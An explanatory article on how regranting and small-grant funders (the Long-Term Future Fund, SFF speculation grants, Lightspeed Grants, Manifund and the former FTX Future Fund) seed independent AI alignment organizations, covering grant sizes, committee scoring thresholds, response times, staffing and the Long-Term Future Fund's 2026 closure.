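# Regranting and small-grant funders that seed independent AI alignment organizations

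## Who gives new alignment groups their first money

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. An independent alignment organization works on that problem, or supports people who do, outside AI companies, universities and government. Many begin as a single researcher with a proposal and no employer, or as two or three people who have not yet registered a charity. The first outside money they receive for a project is usually between $5,000 and $300,000.

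A few small funders specialize in grants of that size. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers mostly worked part-time, made them from 2017 to 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes fast "speculation grants" before its main funding rounds. Lightspeed Grants ran a round in 2023. Individuals with budgets have made grants publicly on the website Manifund since 2023.

### What a first grant buys

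First grants mostly pay for people's time. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months in which the Long-Term Future Fund paid 141 grantees $5.36 million, or about $38,000 each. One of them, Logan Smith, had been receiving $40,000 every six months for two years, which gives an idea of what a researcher's time cost. Computing can be much cheaper. Joshua Clymer, who had not done a technical AI safety project before, got $1,500 to rent graphics processors and published a paper and a benchmark on whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. At the upper end, Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to the field, received $99,330 for a year and set aside $66,000 of it for stipends, enough for one and a quarter full-time posts.

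Some of the grants described in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) came even earlier in a project's life. Neuronpedia, which now makes open-source tools for studying the insides of language models, got its first outside money, $2,500, in July 2023. Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, received $7,200 to do research for five weeks that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Four people together gave the $143,000 that started the research group Timaeus.

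A first grant can also pay for a pilot. EA Funds, the grantmaking body that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. It also argues that the number of people who try to found something depends on how much they must give up to try. Someone weighing months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job will often take the job. EA Funds made this argument while raising money for a new fund, and it does not say how many founders slow funding has deterred, but the mechanism is plausible and fits the examples above.

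### Why large foundations seldom make grants of this size

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it made 232 grants in this area in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Its smallest grants start at $12,000, so it can fund beginners, and it runs some open calls. But it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications.

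The cost of checking explains much of this. Suppose that looking into an applicant properly takes $2,000 worth of a grantmaker's time. That is 0.1 percent of a $2 million grant but 8 percent of a $25,000 one. The small grant may need as many phone calls as the large one, or more, since a beginner has no accounts or past results to read. EA Funds similarly says that funders of established organizations work at a scale where evaluating small grants, or answering within weeks, is rarely practical. Large funders can still act quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* mentions a grant that went from proposal to approval in three days. It allows experienced staff that kind of discretion when the possible gain is high, which does not make quick grants generally available to unknown applicants.

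Legal status also matters. A foundation can easily pay a registered charity, but many first-time applicants are not one. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund writes that grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work bordering on policy accounted for a disproportionate share of time and legal risk.

Projects without charitable status usually get around the problem by using a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for them. AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together on research projects, got its 2025 money from SFF through a sponsor named Ashgro. Lightspeed Grants offered successful applicants sponsorship through another, Hack Club Bank. A sponsor takes care of the paperwork, but funders still have to judge whether the project is any good.

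Donors can also delay funding by each waiting to see whether another will pay first, which Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* calls "donor-chicken". The wait is a nuisance for an established organization, but for someone testing an idea it can add months between a successful trial and the next step.

### The four routes

Large donors can also reach beginners through regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to another person or body, who picks the grants. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023), and in 2023 it agreed to add two dollars to each dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. All four routes are regranting in this broad sense, but they differ in who chooses the grants and how many people have to agree.

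| Route | Who pays | Who decides | Grant size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (2017 to 2026) | Individual donors; Open Philanthropy for part of its life | A committee of mostly part-time fund managers | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Closed in August 2026 |
| SFF speculation grants | Jaan Tallinn | Any one of about 40 "Speculators", each with a budget | $10,000 to $520,000 per recipient in the 2025 round; median about $40,000 | Open |
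| Lightspeed Grants (2023) | Chiefly Jaan Tallinn | About five evaluators, whose valuations a formula combines | Invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million | Gave $9.62 million in 2023; Lightcone Commons now uses a similar method |
| Manifund regranting (since 2023) | Donors to Manifund | Individual "regrantors", each with a budget | About $15,000 on average | Open |

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records 331 grants by 22 regrantors up to mid-2026, totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. Several regrantors often fund the same project, so the average project received about $25,000. Single grants in the latest cycle ranged from $50 towards an experiment on sleep to $200,000 for Forethought, a research group.

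A funding route that is fast, and small by the standards of foundations, can still spend much of its budget on groups that are well past their first grant. The speculation grants in SFF (2025), for example, include $490,000 for a centre at the RAND Corporation and $215,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field.

The main decision left to those who run and fund these programmes is therefore who will choose the grants. Manifund (2025) says that the most important choice it and its donors face is who gets a budget of $100,000 or more. Once a regrantor or Speculator has a budget, the programme relies on that person's judgement for each grant.

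### Jaan Tallinn's part

Two of the four routes depend largely on Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. He was the primary funder of Lightspeed Grants and the only funder of SFF's 2025 round. According to SFF (2025), he also provides all the money for SFF's speculation programme, whose combined budget has grown from $4 million at the start to about $20 million.

Jaan Tallinn made $51 million in grants in 2024, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025). He had committed to give $42 million, or 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, which was $2,100. His five-year pledge ended that year, but he kept giving and pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round.

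Tallinn delegates most of the choosing, so an applicant who fails to interest one Speculator has about 40 others to try. But the money comes from far fewer sources than the list of names suggests, and a change in Tallinn's wealth or priorities would affect both SFF's rounds and its speculation grants. In 2026, Moskovitz joined SFF's main round as a second Funder. According to Manifund, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of that round and Moskovitz $29.0 million. This makes SFF less dependent on Tallinn, but it also means that one of the main alternatives to Moskovitz's foundation now runs partly on his money.

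The decision-makers for these four routes also overlap, so an applicant who tries all four may not get four independent opinions. Oliver Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, co-designed the speculation grants, is a Speculator, and launched Lightspeed Grants.

### How small the small funders are

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on November 1, 2026, allows a rough comparison for 2025. The averages in the last column are calculated from the bulletin's totals.

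| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants or projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million |
| SFF, including speculation grants | $35 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $41,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 20 | $58,000 |

Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave less than 2 percent as much as Coefficient Giving. These figures are best guesses from public information, and they err in several directions. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent gaps, made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so the same dollars can appear under both names in the bulletin. Older totals also overlap. SFF announced $21.29 million for the second half of 2023, which included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants at Tallinn's request. Adding the two programmes' announced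 totals therefore counts that money twice.

The figure for Coefficient Giving is also uncertain because it is the sum of two funds' public grant lists, which omit some large grants and change as the foundation adds or reclassifies others. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for 2025 across technical AI safety, security, and the training and support of people in the field.

2025 was an unusual year for the Long-Term Future Fund. Through 2024 it had been giving $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, and in total it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Manifund's $6 million covers everything that passes through the site. Its 13 active regrantors account for only about $2 million, over a cycle that ran from April 2025 to June 2026.

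Each of these corrections is much too small to close the gap. But they do affect any claim about how much good each dollar did, because a programme looks better when its total leaves out money that somebody else counted.

### What speed gains and what it risks

Sums this small could still matter a great deal if they determine which organizations exist for large funders to support later. EA Funds argues that they do, because big grants to established groups depend on the small grants that got those groups started. Whether this is true of a given grant depends on what would have happened without it, including whether someone else would have paid. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the Long-Term Future Fund was considering a year's stipend for a biosecurity researcher. Meanwhile, the applicant found money elsewhere for most of the year, so the fund paid only the remaining $17,000.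 Had it decided faster, it would have spent more, mostly on months that someone else would otherwise have funded. By the same reasoning, Manifund rates its $335,000 grant to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as less exciting than some others because larger funders had already provided $2 million.

The usual argument for funding unknown people is hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few large successes may make up for the rest. Coefficient Giving illustrates it with two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a donor who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. Coefficient Giving adds that its estimates are probably optimistic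 and that failed grants have real downsides, which in practice can be a reason to prefer the safer grant.

This argument supports tolerating failure, but it doesn't support checking less, as people sometimes assume. Coefficient Giving wants a strategy, clear goals and a tolerable worst case before it takes a gamble. It also puts weight on a good track record, which a first-time applicant usually cannot show. The worst case matters because the arithmetic above assumes that a failed grant does nothing. If 5 percentage points of the risky grant's 90 percent chance of failure were instead a chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would fall by half, to 250.

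Alignment funders face similar, though less stark, cases. In 2023 and 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund paid $40,000 to turn research on steering language models into academic papers, and its managers worried that better steering might also speed up the development of more capable AI. Zhang thought they had made the right decision, but wrote that the fund was still working out how to judge such trade-offs. A longer review might not have resolved the question.

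When one person can approve a grant within a week or two, some projects start that would not have started under a slower funder, because the applicant would have taken a safe job or missed a deadline. The grantmaker also spends less time on each grant. But nobody else may notice that the applicant has a bad record, that the grantmaker is a friend, or that the project could do harm. Whether the speed is worth these risks depends on how often a second reader or another week would have changed the decision, and on whether the grants stopped that way would have been the harmful ones or the unusual ones that turned out well.

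## How the Long-Term Future Fund's committee decided

Officially, several of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored each application, and the fund paid if the average score was high enough. In practice, one manager often did nearly all the work and the chair checked it. This became more common as applications multiplied, because most of the managers had other jobs and little spare time.

### From the form to the payment

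Anyone could apply through an online form, and from 2021 they could apply at any time. The chair assigned each application to a lead fund manager, whom the fund called the "Principal Investigator", and managers rejected the weakest applications after a first look. Zhang and colleagues count 825 applications between May 2023 and March 2024, of which 153 were rejected at this stage. For the rest, the lead manager weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and sometimes interviewed the applicant or asked outsiders for an opinion.

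The amount of outside checking varied a lot. Before paying the $17,000 biosecurity stipend, Linchuan Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then tested the academic's reasoning on a researcher outside academia. For a $1,571 place at a summer school on science diplomacy, described in *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), the lead manager relied on a colleague's good impression of the applicant and left it to him to judge whether the course was useful. That is sensible when a proper investigation would cost more than the grant. But Oliver Habryka also relied partly on references for a much larger grant. According to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), he recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment because of positive references and the understanding she showed in online discussions, although he had engaged relatively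 little with the work's central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them simply.

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), published by the Long-Term Future Fund, describes the scoring rule. The lead manager scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 in August 2023. The threshold rose mainly because the fund was short of money. By spring 2024, after a successful appeal to donors, the threshold was back to roughly its early 2023 level.

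In a hypothetical case, an applicant requests $40,000 for six months of research. The lead manager scores the request +4.5 and two colleagues each give it +2. The average is about 2.83, so the fund would have approved the grant in June 2023 but declined it in August. If only one colleague had scored it, the average would have been 3.25, enough for approval in either month. In August, the second colleague's score would therefore have changed the decision from approval to rejection, even though it was the same as the first colleague's.

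Averaging the scores also favours grants that one manager strongly supports. Scores of +5, +2 and +2 average 3.0 and clear the highest threshold, while three scores of +2.8 do not. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund deliberately leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because the managers thought such grants were more likely to be hits than ones that everybody mildly liked. One example is the grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which passed in a vote. Its lead manager strongly supported it, but two others who examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar, and some worried that the organization's websites might give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. A firm objection could still stop a grant, since scores of +5, +2 and −1 average 2.0, which is not above any of the thresholds.

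The scores were rough, even though they included decimals. Managers were mostly estimating whether a grant would reach the threshold, and took less care over obvious cases, so a +4 did not mean twice as much expected good as a +2. The scores were probably not fully independent either. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund, a spin-off of the Long-Term Future Fund, uses the same scale, and its other managers read the lead manager's assessment before they score. If the Long-Term Future Fund worked in the same order, a persuasive assessment could have pulled the other scores towards the lead manager's. In its early rounds, the Long-Term Future Fund combined independent voting with discussion among all the managers (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

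Zhang describes a borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that excites a fairly prominent mentor but not the fund's managers. The applicant has been to conferences and reading groups and is above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above the old threshold of 2.0 and a bit below the new one of 2.5. A stronger record would help it, and signs of deceit or reckless independent action would count against it. Many beginners fit this description, so the half-point increase mattered a great deal to them. Bergal and colleagues estimated that applying the 2.5 threshold earlier in 2022 would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants the fund had made.

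Once a grant had enough support, the lead manager reviewed the budget. A common rule for personal stipends, especially for new applicants, was to pay about 70 percent of what the person could earn for similar work in industry. Under this rule, someone who could earn $150,000 a year would get $52,500 for six months. The managers wanted to pay enough to keep good researchers from leaving for industry, but not so much that people would apply for the money. The chair and the director of EA Funds then checked the amount. Finally, staff at Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the fund at the time, carried out due diligence and sent the payment.

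### How much it gave, and to how many

The fund made about 820 grants, and the number varied widely from year to year. These figures come from the fund's own reports and posts and, for 2025 and 2026, from Manifund's bulletin.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 150 | Not given | About $1.35 million |
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3 million |
| 2022 | About 830 | About 250 | About $10 million |
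| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | Not given | 20 | $1.2 million |
| First half of 2026 | Not given | 13 | $0.7 million |

The last two rows are counts from a public database that EA Funds updates late. In the second half of October, for example, it added seven grants from early 2026, and EA Funds' own chart shows 18 grants and $1.52 million for the year. Even so, 2025 would need a great many late entries to come close to earlier years. The published accounts do not separate the possible causes of the drop, which include fewer applications, less money and managers with less time.

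The fund's acceptance rate also changed. It was about 16 percent in 2020. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund accepted 37 percent of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, or 50 percent of those that passed the initial screening. The acceptance rate fell to 19 percent over the next 11 months.

The fund reported average grants of around $35,000, but its typical grant was smaller. The 75 grants that Bergal and colleagues list for January to April 2023 averaged about $33,000, with a median of $15,000. The smallest was $1,200, to pay researchers for 40 hours of work finishing a paper. The largest was $220,000 for a year of work by Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher the fund had supported since 2020.

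### How long applicants waited

Until 2021 the fund took applications in three rounds a year. Asya Bergal, who became chair that February, pushed it to accept them continuously. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), she guesses that this was a big improvement because it brought in good projects that funders with fixed rounds or narrower programmes did not see. But managers who used to set aside three busy periods a year now had to track a separate deadline for each applicant. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. In November 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field, collapsed. This sent more applicants to the fund and made each decision harder, because a rejected project had fewer places left to try.

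EA Funds' website said that applicants would hear within eight weeks, and typically within four. The median wait from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, so about half of applicants heard within roughly four weeks. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Bergal warns that the mean is unstable, but a mean so far above the median still implies that some people waited for months.

Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2023), a public question session with several managers, drew complaints about slow decisions. One commenter, Ryan, pointed out that the average response time presumably included many easy decisions, that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and that some applicants had to send several emails and wait weeks past the deadline for an update. He asked the fund to publish its actual response times. Zhang apologized and largely agreed. He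 said a shortage of money caused part of the delay, because managers were holding applications that passed the old threshold but not the new one while they tried to find other funders for them. He also told donors who cared about speed that Manifund was probably faster.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, thought the criticism was too harsh because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and SFF. A commenter who had worked in nonprofit fundraising guessed that 80 percent of institutional funders took longer than two months. One of the managers attributed the trouble to a fivefold increase in the number of grants. Ryan answered that the increase had already lasted between eight months and two years, which was long enough to adapt.

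The fund was quick by the standards of foundations. But someone who has to accept or refuse a job by a certain date plans around the date on the website, and a wrong date can do more harm than a late one. Bergal apologized for setting false expectations and rewrote the application form to say that the fund was short of capacity and might miss applicants' deadlines. The fund already had automatic reminders, and Zhang observed that once managers had ignored one deadline, it became easier to ignore the next, so better reminders would not have solved the problem.

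### Managers with other jobs

In 2020 all five managers were volunteers. By 2023 they generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and until that summer Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. One manager estimated the fund's total staff at about one and a half full-time posts. If that held for the 16 months to April 2023, when the fund evaluated more than 1,000 applications, it had roughly four hours for each, including references, write-ups and emails. Some applications needed only minutes, which left more time for others, but there was clearly not enough for several managers to study most of them.

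One fund manager said in the question session that two or three people rated each application, and more did when a decision was close or the grant was large or risky. Another said that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of applications, which the chair then checked quickly. The two answers are compatible if the chair counts as the second rater. Bergal likewise describes evaluation by one manager and herself as the default, and thought that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

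The fund relied on part-timers because the managers wanted alignment research to be chosen by people who were good at it, and such people rarely give up research to read applications. The grants to Turner are an example of a decision that a generalist with a scoring form would probably not have made. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the direction of Turner's research and had expected little from it, but he could see that the work was good and had produced more insight than he had predicted. He argued that research which proved him partly wrong was especially worth funding.

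But the fund struggled to recruit and keep these managers. Five permanent managers left between mid-2020 and mid-2023, mostly to concentrate on other work, and each new one took up more of the chair's time. Bergal herself worked at Open Philanthropy, and a fellow manager attributed some of the fund's troubles to Bergal's doubt about whether her work for the fund was worth more than her day job. She was also not convinced that people doing good research should take on grantmaking as well, and admits that this made her bad at persuading them to join.

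A former manager commented on Bergal's post that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise, the opposite of the lesson the fund had drawn. The commenter wrote that managers had very little time, training or support, but a fair amount of power. Bergal's suggested remedies included a full-time chair, a return to fixed rounds, and turning the fund into a set of independent regrantors. Zhang went full-time in 2023, and Parikh served as interim chair.

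### Why the managers closed it

In August 2026 the managers announced that they were stepping back. Parikh, by then the fund's lead, gave his own reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. One reason was that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but several funders now ran large programmes for technical research, policy work and career changes. Another was that the managers had other work that seemed more useful to them, such as Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had just launched.

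His doubts about full-time grantmaking are more open to argument. Many people in the field were calling for more grantmakers because they expected very large sums from AI company employees. Parikh thinks the main bottleneck is the ability to notice important things that others underrate and act on them, rather than hours of evaluation. He thinks full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organizations or doing technical work. They have to seek out information that practitioners encounter anyway, and their past commitments make it hard to change course.

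This is a reasonable case for having practitioners judge which lines of research deserve money. It is much weaker for small, urgent requests, such as an applicant who needs a decision on $15,000 by the end of the month. Those requests depend on evaluation hours, which the fund was short of in 2022 and 2023, and Parikh says that processing many small grants benefits greatly from dedicated staff. He may be right that the most valuable decisions need part-time experts, but the fund's record suggests that those experts should not also have to manage the application queue.

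His third reason was the legal friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy work. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund when it closed, could handle most grants comfortably, but many of those that excited Parikh most were in these categories. Over the years he found that he was adjusting what he would consider to fit what the charity could easily process. Some projects were therefore never seriously evaluated, which the fund's acceptance rate would not reflect. Parikh considers the charity's caution reasonable, but did not want to keep working within it.

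Parikh decided against having EA Funds keep the name and appoint new people. He thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular managers, and a new team under the old name would have inherited a reputation it had not earned.

### The last $3.7 million and the Transformative AI Fund

The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects. They would oversee the distribution of this money, mostly through Lightcone Commons' first pooled round. The remaining $0.9 million went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh argued that this plan was faithful to the donors, who had trusted these managers in particular, and that it let the managers spend the money without significantly lowering their standards. Most people with open applications did not have to reapply, because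 the fund forwarded applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them.

The Transformative AI Fund reverses the old fund's main staffing decision by having a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran the AI grants programme at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds also set out to hire a full-time associate to work on grants. Parikh is an adviser. Like its predecessor, the fund takes applications from anyone at any time. Grants are typically below $150,000, and EA Funds expects few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. The scope is somewhat narrower. The old fund could support any work to improve the long-term future, including biosecurity, but the new one considers biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI.

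At its launch in August 2026, EA Funds promised quick and reliable answers but declined to specify a response time until it was confident it could meet one. By November, according to Manifund, the fund was quoting six to eight weeks and warning that replies were taking longer than usual. The quoted wait was no shorter than the old fund's typical wait, although EA Funds had said to expect a slow start while the team was new.

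In its launch announcement, the fund also promised quarterly reports on what it pays for and why, with figures on response times. The old fund's public reporting had become sparser over several years. The first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026. As of November 1, 2026, the fund had published no report, and EA Funds' database listed no grants from any of its programmes, including this fund, for the months since the fund's launch.

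Donors therefore have little evidence yet for judging the new fund. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds, explains on its donor page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that its favourable 2023 evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund no longer applies, because the managers and the remit have changed. It still counts the $0.9 million transfer as a good sign, since the old managers could have given that money away themselves. This is fairly weak evidence, because Parikh helped to decide on the transfer and now advises the recipient. Giving What We Can intends to evaluate the new fund once it has a record of grants, most likely in early 2027.

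## How Manifund's regrantors decide

Each Manifund regrantor has a budget and can decide on a grant alone, without a vote. Manifund's staff look over the grant before paying it. Manifund took this model from the FTX Future Fund, which had tried it a year earlier with about fifty times as much money. At the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, the chair checked each grant and other managers could vote against it.

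### The FTX Future Fund's experiment

The Future Fund was the branch of Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy that paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects. In February 2022 it announced in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* that it had invited 21 people to give away its money. Their budgets were typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, and expired after six months. The regrantors were responsible for finding grant ideas, dealing with the grantees and the quality of the grants. Staff screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the fund's charitable purpose. The fund kept the regrantors' names private and paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants.

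According to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), the programme soon had more than 100 regrantors, with over $100 million set aside for them. By mid-June they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Most of the money went to a few large grants. The 11 grants of $500,000 or more totalled $23 million, while the 110 below $50,000 totalled about $2 million. Staff usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and the student chose the policy work over an offer from a law firm.

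Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about their other methods. They would not otherwise have known about most of the regranted projects, which seemed about as good as the others the fund supported. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as an open call for applications, not counting the regrantors' own time. Staff would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and less often by seeing merit that staff would have missed. But these were the fund's own impressions after less than four months, when few projects had results. It planned a more systematic review for the autumn.

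FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. It had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Fortune (2022). A person familiar with the matter told Financial Advisor that grantees would never receive about $90 million of the money promised. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes a student who had begun a PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant. He never received the money and left on February 1 after failing to find replacement funding.

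Grantees who had already received FTX money risked having to return it, because US bankruptcy law let FTX's estate try to recover payments made within 90 days before the filing. In February 2023 the estate asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month and said it might sue those who did not. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, a post about a court-appointed examiner's findings, explains that the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits over the next year or so without going to court. FTX's lawyers had concluded that the smallest grants would cost more to recover than they were worth, but Molly knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received demand letters. The US arm of Effective Ventures, which hosted the Long-Term Future Fund at the time, asked the court to approve a settlement for all the FTX money it had received in 2022, which was $22.5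 million according to *Habryka's Quick takes*.

The deadline for most claims against FTX grantees passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* lists exceptions for grantees whom the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline, and a commenter in New Zealand noted that other countries might allow more time. A beginner who had spent a grant on rent could therefore wait two years to learn whether they had to repay it, even if the regrantor had chosen them carefully.

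### Who gets a budget

Manifund started its own programme in July 2023 with 14 regrantors and $1.5 million from an anonymous donor, plus smaller contributions. It changed the Future Fund's design by publishing the regrantors' names and their reasons for each grant, and by letting anyone donate to a regrantor's budget. Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, also decided not to pay regrantors at launch because he suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives.

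| Cycle | Regrantors | Starting budget each | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 at launch | $50,000 to $400,000 | About $1.9 million for regrantors |
| 2024 | Not given | Not given | About $3.1 million granted in 2023 and 2024 together |
| 2025 (April 2025 to June 2026) | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0 million granted, from a budget of $2.1 million |
| 2026 (plan) | 10 to 35, depending on funds | $50,000 to $200,000 | $2 million to $5 million sought |

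The 2023 figure comes from *YC W24 Application*, Manifund's application to the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The combined figure for 2023 and 2024 is the dashboard's all-time total of $5.1 million minus the 2025 cycle, which accounts for 146 of the 331 grants. The 331 grants went to 201 projects.

Manifund looks for "taste, dealflow, and hustle" in a regrantor. Taste means having been early and right about people or projects, dealflow means regularly coming across things to fund, and hustle means seeking them out and helping grantees afterwards. Regrantors should ideally have at least five hours a month for the work, but Manifund will take busier people if their jobs bring them good leads. In choosing its 2025 cohort, Manifund also tried to cover different cities, research topics and employers, and mostly avoided professional grantmakers because they could already direct money elsewhere.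 It has since become more eager to invite them, so that they can make grants that are too small or too strange for their employers.

People can also apply to become regrantors. In the first week after the 2023 launch, 15 people applied, and Manifund accepted two and shortlisted four more, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)*. But selection relies heavily on people Manifund already knows, which caused an argument at the launch. Chen and Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's engineer, had just married, and each had a $50,000 budget. A commenter objected that Weinberg was young and had no record as a grantmaker, and asked whether Manifund was choosing its friends. Chen replied that he and Weinberg needed budgets mainly to learn what using the site was like, and invited critics to judge the grants themselves. Weinberg was later one of the four regrantors who gave Timaeus its first money,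 one of the programme's best-known successes. This is only weak evidence of her judgment, because she contributed after another regrantor, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, had funded and endorsed the project.

### From recommendation to payment

A grant usually begins with a conversation. A regrantor may approach someone who has not asked for money, or someone may post a proposal on Manifund's site for regrantors or the public to fund. The regrantor then chooses an amount and writes an explanation, which Manifund publishes along with both parties' names.

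Manifund reviews every grant before releasing the money. Staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with Manifund's charitable mission. They do not allow donations to political campaigns, and they carry out due diligence on for-profit companies. They can veto a grant for any reason, but they defer strongly to the regrantor and do not normally reconsider whether the project is the best use of the money. Once they approve the grant, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site for the recipient to withdraw.

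In 2023 Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it could, when necessary, get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. This speed is possible largely because donors have already paid in and no committee has to meet. A reliable payment process matters too. One grantee praised Manifund for being prompt, recalling that other funders had paid nine months later than promised.

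Publishing everything also lets a larger funder read why a regrantor backed an unknown group, and Manifund says this helped Timaeus when it applied to SFF. In another case, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models, gave $8,000 towards a review of AI safety research. Chen mentioned the project in a post, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest. But some work is too sensitive to publish. Manifund used to send such applicants to SFF, Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which has now closed.

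Joel Becker, a regrantor with a background in economics, writes in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that publicity also made him choose more carefully. He did not want to look dumb in front of his professional peers, so he questioned his own reasoning more than he had when giving to charity privately. This pressure partly replaces a committee, but it works less well when regrantors care little what their peers think or when those peers share their blind spots.

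### Five weeks of Rob Long's time

Becker's grant to Rob Long in October 2023 is an example. Long has a PhD in philosophy and had just published a report on whether AI systems could be conscious. Earlier that year, Becker heard him wonder whether to ask an AI company for access to its models, which he needed for experiments. Long decided against it because he was busy and thought the request might be annoying. Becker found this "preposterous", since Long was one of the world's leading experts on the subject and would have been asking for little more than a desk and access to a model. He thought Long should be considering whether to start a research group.

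The page for the grant, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, includes Long's request and Becker's reasoning. Becker divided Long's work into four parts: a paper with Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic; a paper with the philosopher Jeff Sebo; interviews and other public work; and looking for jobs and funding. He wanted Long to spend more time on the paper with Perez and less on the public work and the search for jobs and funding, which together took about 20 hours a week. That came to 100 hours over five weeks, which Becker raised to 120 to allow for expenses and a possible underestimate. At $60 an hour, his grant was $7,200. He left the fundraising target at $12,000 in case others wanted to pay for the rest of Long's time, and five smaller donations brought the total to $12,020.

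Becker also published his doubts. He did not think Long needed the money "in some sense", and he could change only part of how Long spent his time. He was far out of his depth on AI consciousness, so he relied on Long to make sensible decisions. He disclosed that the two had been housemates for a couple of months, which was how he learned of the opportunity.

Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch". He and Perez had finished their paper on whether an AI system's statements about itself could be evidence of its moral status, and the work had grown into a small research programme. About a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. According to Manifund, Eleos has since raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

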